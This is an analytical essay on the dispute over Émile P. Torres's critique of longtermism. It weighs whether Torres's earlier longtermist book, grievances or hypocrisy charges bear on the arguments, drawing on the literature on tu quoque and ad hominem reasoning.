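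If an EA organisation did turn Torres down in 2019 and the change of mind followed within months, the refusal might have embittered Torres. But Torres's doubts might instead have shown in the application and led to the refusal, or a change in Torres's politics might have led to both the refusal and the change of mind. Torres might also have lost faith earlier and kept quiet while still hoping for a job. In that case the refusal would explain when Torres spoke up, but not what they believed.

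Independent writers regularly apply for posts, propose books and hope for invitations, and much of this comes to nothing, so almost any change of mind they have will follow soon after some disappointment. To show that the supposed pattern of setbacks explains Torres's change of mind, one would also have to count the setbacks that left Torres's opinions unchanged.

Torres and Halstead fell out in the first half of 2019 over an article that Torres had written for Salon about the psychologist Steven Pinker. This was before the change as Torres dates it, so the quarrel could have contributed. But it cannot explain Torres's case against colonising space, which appeared in 2018, or their doubts about Bostrom's definition, which go back to January 2015. Those earlier texts are much milder than the later critique, and a person can have such doubts for years without leaving a movement, so they do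 not show what finally led Torres to leave.

Some of the hostility also came after the criticism. The Wikipedia biography *Émile P. Torres* reports Torres's statement that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, ousted them and removed their writing after they turned against it. In the reply to Balwit, Torres wrote that critics like themselves would never get an EA grant. If Torres is right, the ouster and the exclusion from grants resulted from the change and cannot have caused it, though they may well have made the later articles angrier.

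Dated applications, or emails and drafts from 2019, would do more to settle the matter than further recollections from either side. The reader who doubted that most critics of longtermism are bitter about EA jobs had a good argument against assuming a grudge. The existence of critics without a grievance shows that the objections can persuade people on their merits, but not that they persuaded Torres.

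## Whether the reply answers the arguments

Set out as an argument, the reply has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Torres argues that longtermism is false and dangerous.
2. In 2017 Torres published a book in defence of the broad longtermist idea.
3. Therefore, Torres's arguments against longtermism fail.

Both premises are true, but they would still be true if every one of Torres's arguments were sound, so the conclusion does not follow. A defender of the reply would need to add a principle such as "an argument fails if the person making it used to reject its conclusion". Few longtermists could accept that principle without giving up their own case for the far future. Belfield writes that most of them started out committed to ending extreme poverty or factory farming, and many presumably thought then that present suffering came first.

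A more cautious defender of the reply might conclude only that readers should not take Torres's word for things. Philosophers disagree about how often such claims about credibility are relevant.

### Hypocrisy, inconsistency and a change of mind

Logic textbooks usually class the tu quoque as an ad hominem argument, one that attacks the person who makes a claim. David Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* sets out the standard list. An abusive ad hominem finds fault with the opponent's character or intellect. A circumstantial one puts the opponent's position down to self-interest or bias, as the motive charge does. The tu quoque completes the list. The textbooks typically call all three irrelevant and therefore fallacies, in the sense of deceptively bad arguments. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry separates this sense from the popular one,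 in which a fallacy is a common false belief.)

Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, thinks that textbooks dismiss tu quoque arguments too quickly. In one of his examples, a father who smokes tells his son not to, and the son answers that his father has no right to lecture him. The son has not shown that smoking is healthy, but Aikin, adapting a schema from Trudy Govier, finds a better argument in the son's reply. The father does not follow his own advice, so he is probably insincere, and an insincere person is no authority on the matter.

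Aikin then limits the argument in several ways. The circumstances must be similar, since a father who stays up late can consistently send a small child to bed at 7.30. The conduct must be habitual, so a vegetarian who once gave in to a plate of ribs does not qualify. It must also be the person's own mature choice and fall close in time to the claim. Aikin illustrates these last two conditions with an atheist whose opponent protests, "you were an altarboy!", and comments that "People change their minds."

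Torres's case is harder than the altar boy's because Torres wrote the 2017 book as an adult and a specialist, and the mini-book against longtermism followed little more than three years later. But timing matters in the smoker's case because his present habit suggests he does not believe his own advice. Torres has publicly rejected the earlier view, so the 2017 book is poor evidence that they still hold it.

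A critic can also hold two conflicting beliefs at once. Aikin separates this from hypocrisy, where a person's deeds conflict with their words, and notes that John Woods and Douglas Walton drew a finer, fourfold distinction in 1976. An opponent may reasonably challenge a critic over such a conflict. Lumer (2011), in *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, says that a tu quoque reply is traditionally seen as a legitimate request for coherence but not a good argument.

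Balwit makes a request of this kind. She points out that Torres seems to think extinction would be very bad and says we should care about the long term, and she concludes that Torres is a longtermist. Torres could perhaps accept the label in its broad sense. But the longtermism Torres criticizes includes the further claim that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death, and nothing Balwit cites commits Torres to that claim. The 2017 book doesn't commit Torres to it either, because Torres no longer stands by the book.

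### One argument, with and without the biography

In the reply to Balwit, Torres imagines people who decide against more dangerous technology and live in "wonderful little green communities" for the rest of the Earth's history. Everyone is friendly and owns a kitten. Torres says that this, too, would count as an existential catastrophe. The argument depends on Bostrom's idea of technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that technology could give us:

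1. On Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity.
2. The people in the green communities never reach it.
3. So on Bostrom's definition, their future is an existential catastrophe.
4. No acceptable definition puts a long, happy and freely chosen future in the same category as a nuclear war in which billions starve.
5. So Bostrom's definition is unacceptable.

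The claim that Torres accepted this definition in 2017 neither supports nor contradicts premises 1, 2 and 4, and steps 3 and 5 follow with or without it. The claim is also doubtful, since Torres was complaining about the word "potential" in 2015.

Rejecting the conclusion requires disputing a premise, and the fourth is open to dispute. "Crime" covers both shoplifting and murder, and nobody infers that they are equally bad. Torres could answer that Bostrom also gives his category priority, and if reducing existential risk should come first, it matters a great deal what counts as an existential risk.

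Belfield accepts Torres's reading of Bostrom but denies that the objection applies to later longtermists. Ord wants people to decide what to do with humanity's potential in a Long Reflection, before any substantial enhancement or space settlement. If people then chose to stay human and never leave Earth, Belfield says, longtermists would not necessarily think humanity's potential had been destroyed. This does answer Torres's argument, because it accepts the conclusion about Bostrom but limits what that conclusion shows about later longtermists.

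Torres can point to Ord's statement in *The Precipice*, quoted in the Aeon essay, that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy". Balwit emphasizes the word "forever". On her reading, Ord and Bostrom want to avoid "lock-in", a decision that later generations cannot reverse, so the green communities would be acceptable as long as their descendants remained free to choose otherwise. This seems a fair reading of Ord, but it fits less well with Bostrom's definition as Torres and Belfield understand it, under which a permanent plateau is a catastrophe even if people could have left it at any time. Torres calls the Long Reflection one of the silliest ideas they have come across, but does not argue against it there.

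### What Belfield and Balwit say against the critique

Belfield handles several other objections in the same way, by conceding something about Bostrom and denying that longtermism needs it. When Torres ridicules the 10⁵⁸ simulated people, Belfield answers that trillions of people would still be born if humanity never left Earth and lasted only as long as an average mammal species. Torres also objects to trading lives for minuscule reductions in risk. Belfield thinks the right policies, such as strong arms control, could reduce existential risk by 1 to 10 per cent, in which case the argument need not rely on millionths of a percentage point. On the mass surveillance that Bostrom has explored, Belfield says Bostrom worries about the wrong people, because states and large companies have created most of the danger so far.

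Belfield also denies that longtermism needs total utilitarianism, since Ord finds support for longtermism in conservatism, virtue ethics and our obligations to the past. Torres replies that total utilitarianism is by far the most compelling basis for longtermism, and argues against total utilitarianism with two cases. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people in 1,000 years. Suzy creates a technology that will prevent a million people from being born in 1,000 years. If only the total happiness lost matters, and both cause the same loss, Joey and Suzy have done equally bad things. Anyone willing to torture Joey to stop him should then be willing to torture Suzy, which Torres finds monstrous.

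The example works well against someone who values only total wellbeing. A longtermist who relies on Ord's other reasons can say that Joey is a murderer and Suzy is not, and still regard human extinction as a terrible loss. How much of the movement Torres's criticism applies to therefore depends on what its members believe as well as what its definitions require.

A commenter on *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?* defended Torres on this point. If most people in a movement hold a belief, the commenter argued, critics may attribute it to the movement even if the official definition omits it. Otherwise, any movement could avoid criticism of its most objectionable views by leaving them out of its definition. The reader to whom the commenter was replying partly agreed, but wanted Torres to distinguish criticism of the philosophy from criticism of the people. Torres replied in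 the thread that Bostrom's ideas had hugely influenced leading longtermists. That is plausible, though a movement can keep a founder's conclusions and drop some of the assumptions.

Häggström imagines the head of the CIA telling the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. If 10¹⁴ lives are still to come, the expected loss is 10¹⁴ times 10⁻⁶, or 100 million lives. That is more than the population of Germany, so a president who trusted the arithmetic might decide to destroy the country.

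Belfield calls this a classic objection to every form of consequentialism. A Forum post on the Aeon essay adds that a nuclear attack on Germany could well increase the risk to humanity, for instance by starting a wider war. Balwit says that longtermists have themselves written about the danger of following expected values to extremes, and that Häggström supports longtermism and resents how Torres used the passage. Neither Häggström's support for longtermism nor Torres's former support for it weakens the examples they give.

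Balwit's complaint about selective quotation is the easiest to check. Bostrom's sentence about making existential risk priority number one, two, three and four begins "For standard utilitarians". Torres left those words out and, in Current Affairs, presented the sentence as a demand of Bostrom's "longtermist framework". Torres responds that the target is the view Bostrom articulates, whatever he personally believes, and that Peter Singer discusses Bostrom in the same way. This answers Balwit's point that Bostrom is not a consequentialist, but it does not excuse the omission, because readers need the missing words to know which moral theory leads to the conclusion.

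Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of a recoverable collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next sentence, Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should view both a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres replies that this phrase does "virtually zero work" across Bostrom's writing. Torres may be right about Bostrom's emphasis, but readers of the essay needed to see that sentence to judge.

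Balwit says that Beckstead, who compared lives in rich and poor countries, considered the lives equally valuable in themselves. She adds that he gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty as a graduate student earning about $20,000 a year. Torres praises the donations but replies, "I'm criticizing an idea not the actions of particular people", and insists that a theory has gone wrong if it favours the rich even in principle. Torres is right that Beckstead's generosity doesn't make the passage any more defensible, and by the same standard, having written the 2017 book doesn't weaken Torres's arguments of 2021.

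Torres does not always keep to this standard. Torres opens the reply to Balwit by noting that she worked at Bostrom's institute and was therefore defending her boss. Torres also mentioned cash prizes for popular Forum posts, until learning that the prizes had ended and apologising. This is a circumstantial ad hominem. Balwit's job has no bearing on whether Bostrom wrote "For standard utilitarians". It could matter for her remark that transhumanism is, in her experience, a fringe view among longtermists, because there she is asking readers to trust her.

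### Where Torres's past does matter

In Current Affairs, Torres asks readers for similar trust. Citing several months at CSER, Torres says longtermists widely believe that a friendly superintelligence would make the other risks much more manageable. Torres also says that someone at Bostrom's institute once told Torres existential risk was the most important concept ever invented, and that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects because longtermists had pressured them.

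Nobody can check these claims by reading Bostrom, so it helps to know how much Torres saw, whether Torres has any reason to exaggerate, and what other witnesses say. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2021 that he had raised concerns about Torres with colleagues who were still working with Torres, and had left the decision to those colleagues. If these were the same people, they might have taken the conversation as advice or as pressure.

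A hypothetical example shows how a motive can affect testimony. Suppose a reader gives Torres's critique a 20 per cent chance of being right, then learns that a former longtermist has come to accept it. Suppose also that 40 per cent of people in Torres's position would be converted if the critique were right, but only 10 per cent if it were wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which raises the reader's odds that the critique is right from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50 per cent.

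Now suppose that Torres had a grievance, and that 30 per cent of people with such a grievance would turn against longtermism even if the critique were wrong. The likelihood ratio falls to 40/30, or about 1.33, and the reader ends up at 25 per cent. Torres's testimony now adds much less than it did without the grievance, but the reader is still above the original 20 per cent. The argument about the green communities is equally valid in both cases, and a reader who has worked through it needs Torres's word much less. The testimony of people who knew the same arguments and remained longtermists also counts as evidence, against the critique.

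The early books are also evidence about what people in the field believed, some of it supporting the TESCREAL thesis and some counting against it. In them, one writer takes enhancement, friendly superintelligence, space colonies and existential risk seriously all at once, much as we would expect if the thesis were right. But Brennan complains that Torres treats everyone who believes one of these ideas as believing all the others, and a good counterexample to that assumption is Torres in 2018, who studied existential risk but opposed colonising space. Because both examples come from a single author, they don't show how common either combination of beliefs was.

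A defender could also fairly ask which argument changed Torres's mind, and which step Torres now rejects in the 2017 book's case for making existential catastrophe one of our highest priorities. That would treat the book as a rival argument that might still be correct. Torres's example of Jack, who was never born, gives at least part of an answer. It suggests a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Torres told Balwit that they knew the problems with such views and would gladly discuss them.

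### Torres's charge against EA's leaders

In September 2026 Torres accused EA's leaders of hypocrisy and compared them to televangelists who preach one thing and live in mansions. While promoting *What We Owe the Future* on *The Daily Show*, MacAskill spoke of giving away half of his income. According to Torres, he did not mention that wealthy backers had provided $10 million to promote the book, or that he celebrated its release at a restaurant where the tasting menu cost $438 a head. Torres also objects that Effective Ventures, an organisation MacAskill cofounded, secretly bought a "castle" in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million.

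This charge meets Aikin's condition about time, since the spending and the talk of modesty happened in the same period. Aikin also allows such charges against a movement's public authorities, such as answering Al Gore's case on global warming by pointing to his flights. Whether the spending contradicts the talk of modesty is less clear. MacAskill could give away half of his income while donors paid for publicity. EA's principle is to spend money where it does the most good, and someone who sincerely expected a conference venue to attract large donations would be following it, even if the expectation was foolish. The New Yorker summary that Torres quotes when discussing the castle defends spending "thousands of dollars" on recruiting another Bankman-Fried, which is far less than $18.5 million. The expensive dinner is harder to reconcile with an image of personal modesty.

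Aikin also gives the example of William Bennett, a writer on virtue who turned out to be a heavy gambler. Aikin doubts that the gambling undermined what Bennett had said about honesty, loyalty and courage. Similarly, luxury among EA's leaders could damage their authority on frugality and the use of donations, but it does not affect Greaves and MacAskill's calculation comparing a tiny reduction in extinction risk with a million lives saved. An article in Scientific American warns that hypocrisy charges tend to "short-circuit rational examination" of what people are saying.

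Torres's article is mainly about the EA movement, however, and the billions of dollars Torres expects it to receive when the AI company Anthropic goes public. How EA's leaders have spent money in the past is relevant to whether anyone should welcome the new money.
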